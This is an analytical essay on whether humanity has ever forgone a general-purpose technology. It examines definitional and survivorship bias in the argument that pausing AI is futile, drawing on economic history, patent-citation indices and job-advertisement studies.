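# Has a general-purpose technology ever been forgone? Survivorship and definitional bias in the argument against pausing AI

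## What a general-purpose technology is and what the claim says

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving over a long period, and prompts inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power and electricity are the textbook examples. Economists developed the concept in the 1990s to help explain long-run growth. Some opponents of a pause in AI development claim that humanity has never forgone a general-purpose technology (the no-precedent claim) and conclude that it will not forgo AI. How well the no-precedent claim supports that conclusion depends a good deal on how economists decide which technologies count as general-purpose.

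### Steam, electricity and the three criteria

The earliest steam engines only pumped water out of mines. Engineers spent more than a century making them more efficient, and coupled the piston's back-and-forth motion to a turning shaft. After that, an engine could drive a mill, a locomotive or a ship. Railways and iron steamships were major inventions in their own right, and both depended on the engine.

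Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, trace a similar path for electricity. An early use was the telegraph, in the early 19th century. Later, electricity replaced gas lighting and ran small motors and streetcars. The larger effects came when people rearranged their work around it. A steam-powered factory ran its machines off one central drive shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to the shaft. Once each machine had its own electric motor, the owner could arrange the machines in the order the product passed through them. That layout, along with machine tools able to cut pre-hardened steel, opened the way to Ford's assembly line. Electricity also made possible devices with no steam-age counterpart, including the computer, which in turn made the internet possible.

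The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg generalised from such histories in a 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* Later writers have mostly kept their three criteria, which the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists as wide use, a capacity for ongoing technical improvement, and a capacity to enable innovation in the sectors that apply the technology.

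Wide use means that the technology reaches most of the economy. Continuing improvement means that it becomes cheaper, more efficient or more versatile over decades, as steam engines and generators did. Complementary invention is a feedback loop. When engines improve, it becomes more profitable to invent things that run on them, and those inventions enlarge the market for engines, which makes engines worth improving again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg saw this loop as a possible source of sustained growth, which explains their title.

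Wide use alone is too broad a test for a general-purpose technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of an invention whose effect on growth wears off. Productivity grows faster while people are adopting bulbs. Once the market is full, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than it did before the bulb. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because people keep developing inventions that build on it.

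Bekar and colleagues treat a general-purpose technology as a body of knowledge, such as how to generate and distribute electric current, rather than a single device such as the dynamo. Their definition doesn't require a large economic effect. Lasers qualify because they have uses in astronomy, shops and hospitals and made many later developments possible, although they caused no great upheaval in the economy. Other economists do require a long-lasting, economy-wide effect. Under either definition, the label goes to technologies that have already spread, which is the first problem with the no-precedent claim.

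### The list of twenty-four

The usual count comes from *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, which lists 24 general-purpose technologies in all of human history. The list starts with the domestication of plants, around 9000 to 8000 BC, and runs through writing, bronze, iron, the water wheel, printing, the steam engine, electricity and the computer to biotechnology and nanotechnology. It also includes three ways of organising production: the factory system, mass production and lean production. Biotechnology and nanotechnology were included partly because of what they were expected to become, and more than a decade later Bekar and colleagues still described both as emerging.

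Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar count twenty-four general-purpose technologies because they define the term broadly. They include technologies with a single use if that use runs through the whole economy, so their list has the three-masted sailing ship, which only moves things from one place to another. In a review of their book, *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why the list included the wheel but not the pulley or the ball-bearing, and ships but not the screw. He also wondered whether "factory production" was a technique at all.

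Bekar and colleagues reply that technologies form a continuum from the very specific to the very general, and that economists can usefully mark off one end of it even if the boundary is fuzzy. They also report that some scholars accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electrification and, with less agreement, information technology. The National Science Board's examples, however, include chemical engineering, a discipline that is not among the 24. The length of the list matters for the no-precedent claim because an unbroken run of 24 cases would be much stronger evidence than an unbroken run of three.

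### From the list to a law of history

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, brought the count to general readers in 2023 with *The Coming Wave*, written with Bhaskar. The book describes history as a series of waves, in each of which a generation of technology anchored in a new general-purpose technology spreads worldwide. Its second chapter, as quoted in akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, takes the figure of "just twenty-four" from "one major study". According to Air University's review, the book says that 24 such technologies have spread across the globe and that a 25th is on its way.

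Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every foundational technology, from the pickaxe to the telephone, has become cheaper and easier to use and has spread widely. "Proliferation like this is the default," they write in their summary of *The Coming Wave*. They attribute it to competition among inventors, academics and entrepreneurs. For AI and synthetic biology, the two technologies at the centre of their coming wave, they add rivalry between states, very large financial rewards and an open research culture. They think a series of moratoriums is unlikely because they find it hard to see what would persuade a state or a company to give up such advantages on its own.

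*AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warns that professional historians of technology would find the picture of waves simplistic. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not themselves conclude that restraint is pointless. Their first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but their thirteenth is titled "Containment Must Be Possible", and they finish with ten steps towards containment. One step is to use choke points in the industry to give regulators and defensive technologies more time. Mitcham and Fuchs quote Suleyman, who thinks it is possible to slow the wave "at least for some period of time and in some areas".

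Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a stronger version of the claim in *The future of AI is already written*, published on 6 October 2025 on the website of Mechanize, a company that builds AI agents to take over whole jobs. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation, and that bans and barriers only delay it. They cite two patterns as evidence. The first is that inventors working independently tend to invent the same thing soon after its prerequisites exist. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The second is that societies with no contact develop similar techniques, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did with irrigation and currency.

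Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear power and human cloning look like exceptions. They argue that nuclear power was easy to constrain because coal, oil and gas can largely replace it at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, so they regard those as the proper test, and many countries built them. They concede that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

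The remaining thesis covers technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Barnett and colleagues write that delaying or regulating these may be possible, but "forgoing the technology entirely seems to be beyond our capabilities". AI is their main example. They argue that a machine could in principle perform any task, so a nation that chose to do without AI would soon fall far behind the others.

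Mechanize sells automation, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to work there. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the examples rather than rely on the authors' standing. The essay does not mention the 24 technologies or use the term "general-purpose technology", and Suleyman and Bhaskar hedge their law with "almost every". The unqualified claim that there is no precedent is therefore a little stronger than anything in either text. It combines the list from *Economic Transformations* with the confidence of the Mechanize essay.

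### Forgoing, pausing, regulating and refusing locally

Delay, regulation and forgoing are easy to confuse, and Suleyman's word "containment" covers all three. In a passage that Coll Rowe reprinted in *From the Page* (2025), Suleyman uses the word for any power to restrain a technology, from limiting its use to shutting it down, whether it is still in the laboratory or already on the market. The no-precedent claim is much narrower because it concerns only forgoing.

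To forgo a technology is to choose to leave it undeveloped or unused worldwide and indefinitely, even though it is feasible. Human cloning comes closest to a familiar example, though Barnett and colleagues' reservation about time applies. To pause is to halt or slow development for a limited time or until developers meet some condition. OpenAI's two-week halt to part of its model training, announced in August 2026, was a pause.

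Regulation lets a technology go ahead under rules, which is how governments treat nuclear power. Local refusal means that one society bans or abstains from a technology while others carry on with it. The Ottoman Empire, for example, tried to ban the printing press as it spread through Europe. According to Air University, the attempt failed.

These differences determine what could count as a counterexample. A local refusal, even one that lasts for centuries, is not a case of forgoing if the technology is in use elsewhere. Strict rules that make a technology expensive and rare don't count either, and neither does a pause that ends when its planners intended. To refute the no-precedent claim, someone has to find a technology that the whole world left alone and show that it would have become general-purpose.

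### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument against a pause runs like this:

1. Humanity has not forgone any of the known general-purpose technologies.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. So humanity will not forgo AI.
4. So a pause in AI development is futile.

Suleyman and Bhaskar assert premise 2 outright, but economists have been more careful. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) agree that AI deserves a special status among technologies, but they note that a technology can be influential without being general-purpose, and they leave open whether AI meets the definition. Four years later, Baily and colleagues still call generative AI's future effect on productivity uncertain. Anyone who accepts premise 2 today is therefore relying partly on a forecast, whereas most of the 24 technologies were listed for effects they had already had.

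The charge of definitional bias against premise 1 is that a technology must be widely used to count as general-purpose, which excludes any that were stopped before they spread. No forgone technology could therefore have qualified, whatever people had done. If so, premise 1 is true by definition and is not a finding about human behaviour.

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that passed some filter, such as estimating the risks of opening a restaurant by interviewing only owners whose restaurants are still in business. Here, a technology passes the filter if it survives long enough for historians to record it as important. The charge of survivorship bias is an objection to the inference from 1 and 2 to 3. A pattern among technologies that passed the filter may be a poor guide to one whose fate is still undecided, even if everyone agrees that it has the potential to become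 a general-purpose technology.

Neither bias affects the step from 3 to 4. That step needs the extra premise that a delay is worthless unless it is permanent, and people who ask for a pause usually want to use the time for something. Barnett and colleagues do not supply this premise. They concede that delay may be possible but object to it because full automation would bring medical cures and material abundance, which they would rather have sooner. Their objection is that a pause would delay these benefits, and it would be just as strong if many technologies had been forgone in the past.

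## Why a technology stopped early cannot meet the definition

Each of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology takes time to meet, so a technology stopped early cannot qualify. An imagined example shows how late in its life a technology gets the label.

### From the laboratory to most of the economy

Suppose a laboratory produces a wire that carries electric current at room temperature without losing any energy as heat. Existing materials must be very cold to avoid this loss. The first lengths are brittle and expensive, and the only buyers are makers of hospital scanners, which need powerful magnets. The table shows what an observer could say about each criterion over the next forty years.

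| Year | Events | Continuing improvement | Complementary invention | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A laboratory makes the first wire | None yet | None yet | No |
| 5 | The price falls by nine-tenths | Begun | None yet | No |
| 12 | An engineer builds a scanner that fits in an ambulance | Twelve years of it | One example, in one industry | No |
| 25 | Factories install motors wound with the wire | Clear | Several industries | Begun |
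| 40 | Power grids, trains, ships and computers depend on it | Clear | Most industries | Yes |

*Engines of Power* (2021) divides wide use into the variety of things a technology does and the range of industries that use it. Screws have a very wide range but little variety, since people everywhere use them to fasten things. In year 12 the wire does one job in one industry, so it has neither variety nor range.

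Electricity and computers also started slowly. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau (2005) say that such a technology should spread to most sectors, and they date the start of its era to when it reaches a one per cent share in the median sector. For electricity, measured by its share of horsepower in American manufacturing industries, that date is 1894. The world's first large power station, Pearl Street in New York, was running twelve years earlier. For computers they choose 1971, nearly two decades after mainframes were used to predict the winner of the 1952 presidential election. A halt in the early 1890s would have left electricity below even this low threshold.

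Bekar and colleagues are less precise about the computer, writing that it was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950, clearly was one in 1990, and that people can argue about when it changed. One of the six characteristics in their full test is that the technology has no close substitutes, and this also tends to appear late. Nothing could now replace electricity in a computer, but one of its early uses was lighting, which gas already provided.

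Now suppose that in year 12 every government bans the wire because making it poisons workers, and the ban holds. A historian writing in year 100 will find an expensive material that improved hospital scanners for a few years. The motors, grids and trains that would have used it do not exist, so the historian has no reason to class the wire as anything but medical equipment. It does not meet the definition of a general-purpose technology, although its physical properties are the same as in the history without the ban.

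### "Eventually comes to be widely used"

*Economic Transformations*, the book behind the list of twenty-four, defines a general-purpose technology as a single generic technology that starts with much scope for improvement and "eventually comes to be widely used", with many uses and many spillover effects (quoted in Korzinov and Savin, 2016, *Pervasive Enough?*). The word "eventually" means that a young technology does not have to be widespread yet. A historian could call the computer of 1950 a general-purpose technology, knowing what it later became. A technology that the world stops for good in year 12 cannot qualify this way, because it has no later use.

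Bekar and colleagues are the same three economists, and their newer definition uses the present tense, requiring that the technology "is widely used across most of the economy", so they don't apply the label to the computer of 1950. The banned wire meets neither version of their definition. Bresnahan also puts wide use first among his criteria. In a chapter on how people come to invent such technologies, he separates what can be seen in hindsight from what the inventor could have known at the time. Economists usually apply the label in hindsight.

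The no-precedent claim has a definitional bias because people could have stopped any number of promising technologies early, and none would count as a forgone general-purpose technology.

However, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar did not keep strictly to their own definition, since they listed biotechnology and nanotechnology partly on promise. If the world had banned nanotechnology in 2006, a year after their book came out, they would have had to remove it from the list under their definition. Critics of the no-precedent claim could then have pointed to the missing entry, but they cannot do this for a technology that disappears before anyone thinks of listing it.

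### Stopped early, given up late, or refused in one place

Definitional bias hides only the technologies that the whole world stopped before wide use. If people give up a technology after wide use, it is already on the list. Bekar and colleagues mention two general-purpose technologies that declined in this way. The three-masted sailing ship has almost disappeared, and the Victorian steam engine survives only in specialised niches. Other technologies replaced them, so neither was forgone, but both are still on the list.

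If people had renounced electricity in 1930, it would still be on the list, and the no-precedent claim would be false. None of the twenty-four was renounced in this way, which tells us something about how people behave once whole economies depend on a technology. It tells us much less about whether people can stop a technology that only a few laboratories and hospitals use.

A refusal in one region is also visible, because the technology's use elsewhere shows what the region went without. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago gives the example of the wheel. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya had no carts or wagons either, although they built raised limestone roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago disagrees, because people can push carts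 and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

The wheel is on the list of twenty-four because of what it did in other parts of the world. Before the Spanish arrived, Mesoamerica was in effect cut off from those places. A Mesoamerican historian who knew nothing of other continents would have had no more reason to list the wheel than any other toy. This is the nearest real equivalent of the banned wire, except that Drago cites no decision to hold the wheel back. The case shows how little trace an undeveloped technology can leave, but it does not show that anyone chose to forgo one.

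Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed restraint all concern technologies that were already in use somewhere. Catholic monarchies tried to control printing through licences and censorship. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which spread over the internet anyway. These cases are relevant to whether a government can contain a technology that works. In none of them did the whole world try to stop a technology before it was widely used, and the list of twenty-four cannot provide an example of that.

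### Defining the class by potential

Defenders of the no-precedent claim can avoid the problem by choosing another definition. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) quotes one from earlier work, under which general-purpose technologies have "the potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors". The banned wire would then qualify in year 12, or even in year 0, so evidence could contradict the claim that none was forgone.

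Whether a general-purpose technology has ever been forgone is much harder to establish if the definition requires only potential. Bekar and colleagues think that many technologies have the potential to become general-purpose, but that to do so a technology must also interact strongly with other technologies, and engineers must make it efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt. Their example of a disappointment is the hydrogen fuel cell, which has many of the right characteristics but has so far not become efficient enough. Under the potential-based definition, the fuel cell may well be a general-purpose technology that never spread, but it is not a forgone one, because the obstacle they describe is technical.

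A technology could also fall short of its potential without any technical defect or ban, as Korzinov and Savin show with a mathematical model of invention. In the model, several combinations of technologies can satisfy each consumer need, and the potential general-purpose technology appears in at least one workable combination for every need. Researchers pursue the combinations without knowing how difficult each will be, and the first combination to succeed for a given need wins. If the winning combinations happen to leave out the potential general-purpose technology, it stays marginal.

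A general-purpose technology does better in the model when knowledge spreads easily among researchers and from one product to another. It does worse in the long run when the ranking of products by expected profit keeps changing, because researchers then discover a smaller network of technologies and the economy becomes locked into the ones it has. *Deep learning, deep change?* describes a related danger outside the model, which is that potential users and suppliers may all decide to wait when a technology changes quickly.

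Korzinov and Savin know which technology has the most potential because they assigned it that potential. A historian would have to estimate it, then find out whether the technology failed because of cost, bad luck or a deliberate decision. To show that no general-purpose technology was forgone in this sense, someone would have to do this for a broad sample of technologies that never spread. Barnett and colleagues do not attempt this. Their list of twenty-four is not such a sample, since almost everything on it fulfilled its potential.

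The definition also has to stay the same from one premise to the next, but it shifts easily, as two 2023 papers on large language models show. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated which work tasks the models could affect, and treated their potential to affect many occupations as a key attribute of a general-purpose technology. *Position*, a critical review of common claims about language models, applied the criteria from *Economic Transformations* and found it hard to assert that the models qualified, partly because they might not be robust enough for use in many parts of the economy.

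An opponent of a pause who applies the strict definition to past technologies and the potential-based one to AI uses "general-purpose technology" in two different senses. If both premises use the strict definition, "AI is a general-purpose technology" already means that AI has spread across the economy, so the argument adds nothing about today's systems. Nor does the premise cover more capable systems that nobody has built. If both premises use the potential-based definition, the argument requires the missing survey of technologies that never spread.

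### Technologies with "quick, overwhelming" advantages

Barnett and colleagues do not rely on either definition. A technology can offer a quick, overwhelming advantage even if nobody adopts it, so their claim is not true by definition.

But they cannot use the list of twenty-four as evidence for it, because some of the best-known entries were slow to bring benefits. Jovanovic and Rousseau report that American productivity growth fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s. It began to rise only after 1915, as centralised power grids and machines with their own motors spread. The arrival of the microprocessor in 1971 likewise did not reverse a decline in productivity growth that had begun more than a decade earlier. A condition that requires quick advantages might therefore exclude electricity and computers, although both proved enormously important.

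Drago objects that the position is unfalsifiable. He points out that the Mechanize essay first claims that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions exist, then later limits the claim to those with a decisive advantage. If people leave a feasible technology undeveloped, a defender can say that its advantage must not have been decisive. The defender is then inferring usefulness from adoption, which makes the claim as empty as one that builds wide use into the definition.

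Drago similarly objects that a defender can answer every example of an unused technology by saying that it will spread eventually, and no date will ever be late enough to prove the defender wrong. He adds that if the Romans had never invented their unusually durable concrete, nobody would know that modern concrete lacked anything.

His charge is right about anyone who argues like this, but the claim can be defended without this reasoning. People can often estimate a technology's advantage before anyone adopts it. Physicists can calculate the approximate force of a bomb before building it, and an energy company can compare the expected cost of a reactor with that of a coal plant. Barnett and colleagues use such estimates to set aside nuclear energy and human cloning, and neither judgement depends on how many countries adopted the technology.

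Such estimates are good enough to make the claim testable. They will miss some technologies, since even the breadth of the computer's uses came as a surprise. But suppose that military planners in several countries expected a new weapon to win wars within five years, that engineers agreed they could build it, and that every government left it unbuilt for a century. Barnett and colleagues would then be wrong, and could not reasonably reply that the weapon must have been useless.

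The weakness is in how they chose their terms. They give no figure for how quick or how large an advantage has to be, and they state the condition only after discussing nuclear energy and cloning, the two awkward cases it excludes. They also don't say how long restraint must last to count as forgoing, so nobody can tell whether three generations without cloning would be enough. Drago's charge therefore applies more to their handling of the exceptions than to the claim. They could answer it by setting the thresholds before looking for cases.

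### Deciding which cases count

*No True Scotland*, an essay on technology in premodern societies, discusses a similar problem. The claim that all civilisations converge on the same technologies is circular if a society needs those technologies to count as a civilisation. People who believe the claim can then dismiss any society that took a different path as not a true technological civilisation.

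The essay examines five ways of deciding which societies count as technological civilizations, including monumental architecture, lasting art and a contribution to the Industrial Revolution. None gives a defensible boundary. The essay proposes to "rule technological civilizations in, not out" by admitting a broad set of cases and then judging how much we can learn from each.

The essay is about societies, so it applies to general-purpose technologies only by analogy, but the same habit is easy to fall into here. A defender of the no-precedent claim can dismiss a stopped technology because it never spread, because it had good substitutes, or because too little time has passed. Each reason may be fair for a particular technology, but a defender who chooses among them after seeing the case can reject any counterexample.

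Critics can make the opposite mistake and present every abandoned invention as a would-be general-purpose technology. The economic historian Field, whom Bekar and colleagues quote, gives the felt-tipped pen as an example of an innovation that is literally general-purpose but only marginally better than what came before. Bekar and colleagues exclude it because it has many close substitutes. A critic who cites a stopped technology as evidence should likewise have to show that it could have done something that the alternatives did poorly.

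Whether nuclear power counts as a general-purpose technology depends on the test used. Vernon Ruttan, in a 2006 book on military procurement and technology, counted nuclear energy among six general-purpose technologies. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) gives nuclear power and the brain-scanning method fMRI as examples of influential technologies that lack the necessary generality. A worldwide decision to abandon nuclear power would therefore refute the no-precedent claim under Ruttan's classification but not under the 2022 paper's.

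## Whether general-purpose technologies can be recognised before they spread

If early evidence showed which technologies would become general-purpose, historians could record one that was stopped as a probable loss even though it never came into wide use, and the definitional bias would shrink. Since the early 2000s, economists have tried to identify these technologies before they spread, mostly using patent records. They have had some success, but they usually need a decade or more of data, and their best-known test failed to identify electricity.

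### A score from patent citations

A US patent lists the earlier patents it builds on. If later patents from many different fields cite an invention, it has probably been useful in all of those fields. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, measured this with a generality index that Trajtenberg had earlier developed with two colleagues:

G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

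Each s is the share of the invention's later citations that come from one technology class. Suppose ten later patents cite an invention, four from one class, three from a second, two from a third and one from a fourth. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.30, so the invention scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If all ten citations come from one class, it scores 0. A patent with a single citation also scores 0, whatever its merits, and an uncited patent has no score. Almost half of all patents receive one citation or none.

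Patents with few citations score too low on average, because a handful of citations can't reach many classes. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, which raises the score of the invention in the example from 0.70 to 0.78. The correction works on average, but the corrected score is very noisy when N is small. A patent with two citations scores 1 if the citations come from different classes and 0 if they come from the same one.

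This is a serious problem for a technology stopped early. In the imagined case of the room-temperature wire, every government bans the invention in year 12. Hall and Trajtenberg estimate that a typical patent receives over half of its citations within six years of the application, so the first patents on the wire would have collected some before the ban. If those citations came from several fields, a historian might notice. But Hall and Trajtenberg expect citations to general-purpose technologies to arrive more slowly, since other industries need time to adapt. Because of the ban, the engineers who would have cited the wire in year 25, when factories would have taken it up, never file their patents.

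Citations can come very late. Siemens patented an aspect of computer architecture in 1976, and almost nobody cited the patent until after it expired in 1994. It then gathered more than 200 citations. If the world had given up that line of work in 1990, the patent would have looked worthless. The index therefore reduces the definitional bias but does not remove it.

Hall and Trajtenberg hoped that measures of this kind would help identify general-purpose technologies in their early stages. They started with the 780 most heavily cited of nearly three million patents granted between 1967 and 1999, and kept those in the top fifth on three measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and the growth of their patent class over the following five years. Of the twenty that remained, eighteen concerned information and communication technology, mainly software and internet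 commerce. The other two covered absorbable surgical stitches and a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment.

Hall and Trajtenberg called the result a "qualified success", which seems fair, since the method identified computing without being designed to look for it. But it did so after computing had spread. The first step would have excluded any technology stopped before it drew many citations. They also say that the patents they found are symptoms of a general-purpose technology's diffusion and need not be its source. A technology that was stopped would have produced few such patents.

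### Electricity, gene splicing and nanotechnology

Electricity ought to be an easy case, but Moser and Nicholas concluded in 2004 that patent evidence contradicted the idea that it was a general-purpose technology. They compared how often and how widely inventors between 1976 and 2002 cited electrical, chemical, mechanical and other patents from the 1920s. The electrical patents were unusually original, in that they rarely cited earlier work, but they had lower generality scores, fewer citations each and shorter citation lags.

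Bekar and colleagues reject this conclusion. An inventor who patents a television or a kitchen appliance has no reason to cite electricity generation, although the product is useless without it. Much of the redesign of factories around electric motors involved no patents. Moser and Nicholas also left out computers and communications for lack of data, and their method attributes an electrical contact made from a new silver-copper alloy to chemistry. Bekar and colleagues think patents can give a minimum estimate of what a technology made possible, but cannot show that it is not general-purpose.

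These objections support electricity's status as a general-purpose technology, but they also give some reason to doubt the index. Even with half a century of hindsight, the index ranked electricity, the textbook example, below chemicals. A low score for a technology that was stopped is therefore weak evidence that the world lost nothing important.

High generality scores can also be misleading. Hall and Trajtenberg found that chemical patents tended to be the most general, but the US patent office splits organic chemistry into many closely related classes and gives some areas of physics only one. Citations from neighbouring branches of chemistry can therefore look like citations from distant fields.

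Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, had a more favourable result. They studied patents associated with the Cohen-Boyer method of gene splicing, which joins pieces of DNA. The method was new when biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. Feldman and Yoon compared the patents with a control group of similar origin, looking for complementary technologies, a wide range of applications and a break with earlier practice. They concluded that patent data may reveal the characteristics of a general-purpose technology.

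The control group makes this a better test than a bare count of citations. But Feldman and Yoon chose gene splicing because it was already a credible candidate, and they used decades of citations that were unavailable to an observer in 1974. They showed that the method can confirm a promising case in retrospect.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, comes closer to a real forecast. In *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007) compared nanotechnology patents from 1990 to 1993 with patents on computers, which they treated as general-purpose, and on drugs, which they did not. With US patent classes, the 1990 averages were 0.620 for nanotechnology, 0.612 for computers and 0.386 for drugs. With international classes, nanotechnology led computers by much more, 0.642 to 0.443.

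Youtie and colleagues found that nanotechnology scored higher than drugs in every year and under every classification. They write that it also scored higher than computers in every measurement, but in their own figures computers were slightly ahead on US classes in 1992 and 1993.

Youtie and colleagues also checked whether early computing patents had looked general. Software patents from 1975 to 1979 scored between 0.63 and 0.68, against 0.49 for all patents in those years. This is encouraging, but the scores depend on later citations, so nobody could have calculated them in 1979. The nanotechnology patents were also at least thirteen years old when the paper came out. Youtie and colleagues warn that such tests suit mature technologies and are hard to apply to emerging ones.

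### Job advertisements and the case of AI

Companies often look for people with a skill before they have anything to patent, so job advertisements can provide earlier evidence than patents. For *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) searched about 202 million online job advertisements, placed in the United States between January 2010 and October 2019, for mentions of 21 emerging technologies.

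They measured wide use by how evenly a technology's job advertisements were spread across industries. They measured continuing improvement by the number of research jobs that mentioned the technology and by those jobs' share of all its advertisements. They measured complementary invention by how evenly the research jobs alone were spread across industries. They considered a technology likely to be general-purpose if it ranked near the top on all of these measures.

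Machine learning and a cluster of related skills, including data science and natural language processing, ranked at or near the top throughout. By 2019 the cluster looked more general than telecommunications, which other researchers had already classified as general-purpose. Goldfarb and colleagues thought most of the other technologies were unlikely to become general-purpose in their current form, but acknowledged that they might have assessed some, such as quantum computing, too early.

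Their measures also predicted how patent-based measures would change five years later, better than earlier patent data alone did. This is some of the best evidence that general-purpose technologies can be identified in advance, but it shows one indirect measure predicting another. Goldfarb and colleagues say there is no agreed list of correct answers to check the ranking against.

Estimates of task exposure, such as those in *GPTs are GPTs*, can be made even earlier, because someone can judge which tasks a system could affect before any employer adopts it. In principle, researchers could have made such an estimate for a technology the day before it was banned. To know how far to trust that estimate, they would need similar ones for older technologies, made before those technologies spread or failed.

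More recent evidence on AI is suggestive but incomplete. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, more than 80 per cent of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, from a wider range of fields than the patents covered. Those patents predate the chatbots that made generative AI famous. Complementary invention is one of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology, but in 2025 Baily and colleagues still described the effect of technology on the innovation process as a crucial open question.

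There is respectable evidence that AI will turn out to be general-purpose, but it concerns the technology's potential and early use. It supports calling AI general-purpose today only under the definition based on potential.

### The two forecasts on the list

*Economic Transformations* listed only two general-purpose technologies, biotechnology and nanotechnology, partly for what they were expected to do, and expectation mattered more for one than for the other. Even the internet, another of the youngest entries, was already widely used when the book appeared in 2005.

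Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar wrote in 2005 that gene splicing and related inventions had made biotechnology "a true process GPT", meaning a way of making many different products. Its place on the list rests both on a technique that already worked and on forecasts of how far it would spread.

The case for calling nanotechnology a general-purpose technology depended much more on forecasts. Inventors had filed few nanotechnology patents before the late 1980s, and researchers disagreed about what the word covered. Youtie and colleagues counted 12,553 US nanotechnology patents between 1983 and 2005 using keywords, but only 2,639 using the patent office's category. Anyone who later checks the forecast will first have to decide which set of patents it was about.

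Bekar and colleagues say that biotechnology and nanotechnology both had visible potential early on, and cite works from 1996 and 1997. That is early for nanotechnology but rather late for biotechnology, since gene splicing was by then more than twenty years old. They add that the internet and the computer both came as surprises, because people had invented them for specific uses.

If governments had stopped all four of these technologies at an early stage, critics of the no-precedent claim might now name nanotechnology and biotechnology as possible losses, but they would probably not think of the computer. Four cases are too few to give a success rate, especially since Bekar and colleagues picked them as illustrations.

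### A study that would test the claim

A fair test would have to start with candidate technologies and follow them forward. Researchers would first fix the rules for inclusion. They would then choose a date, say 1950, and list every technology that people at the time had good reason to think might become general-purpose, using only evidence from before that date, such as technical reports, patents, forecasts and early orders. They would track every candidate for the same period, perhaps fifty years, and repeat the test from other starting dates.

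Each candidate could spread, fail on its own, or be stopped deliberately. Governments might also restrict a technology without ending it, or stop it in only one country, and the researchers would have to record these cases separately. The table uses invented numbers to show how the results would bear on the no-precedent claim.

| Outcome after fifty years | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Became general-purpose | 18 |
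| Failed because of cost, technical trouble or better rivals | 72 |
| Stopped worldwide by decision | 10 |

Suppose that ten of a hundred candidate technologies were stopped, and that only eighteen of the other ninety became general-purpose. If the ten were equally promising, about two of them would have become general-purpose. A critic who said that the world had forgone ten general-purpose technologies would be wrong, and so would a defender of the claim that it had forgone none, but nobody could say which two had been lost.

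The assumption that stopped candidates were as promising as the rest could be wrong in either direction. Barnett and colleagues would expect people to stop the technologies that are easiest to do without, as they say happened with nuclear power, which would make the stopped candidates less promising. But governments may be more inclined to ban a technology because it is powerful. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing each stopped candidate with others that looked similar at the start.

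Hype makes it especially important to know what share of candidates fail. Goldfarb and colleagues list cloud computing, blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and the internet of things among recent technologies that someone has claimed are general-purpose. They observe that such claims generally rest on wide interest and neglect the other two criteria. If one of these technologies had been banned at the height of its publicity, people could easily have regarded it as a lost general-purpose technology. A study should also include a random sample of technologies that nobody expected much from, because following only the famous candidates would miss surprises such as the computer.

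It would be difficult to distinguish technologies that failed from those that were deliberately stopped. Companies may all hold back from a new technology because each expects the others to, as in an economic model that Youtie and colleagues describe. The threat of a ban could make companies hold back before any government acted, and the record would then show a commercial failure. Hype could instead help a mediocre technology spread. Researchers would therefore need to examine why investors left, as well as whether there was a law against the technology.

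None of the patent or job-advertisement studies does all this. The study by Goldfarb and colleagues comes closest, because it took its candidates from the "hype cycle" lists that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. Gartner compiled those lists before anyone knew the outcome, and they include technologies that came to little. As a check, Goldfarb and colleagues also chose technologies that had appeared on the covers of *Science* or *Nature* between 2000 and 2015, which gave them eight of the same technologies and one new one, fracking.

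But they kept only the technologies that also appeared as skills in their database of job advertisements from the 2010s. A technology abandoned in 1998 would probably have been missing from that database, so this second step reintroduces survivorship bias. They also had no reason to record whether anyone had tried to stop a candidate. A researcher could go back to the full Gartner lists, restore the missing technologies and record attempts to stop any candidate, although a fifty-year follow-up of the first list would not finish until 2045.

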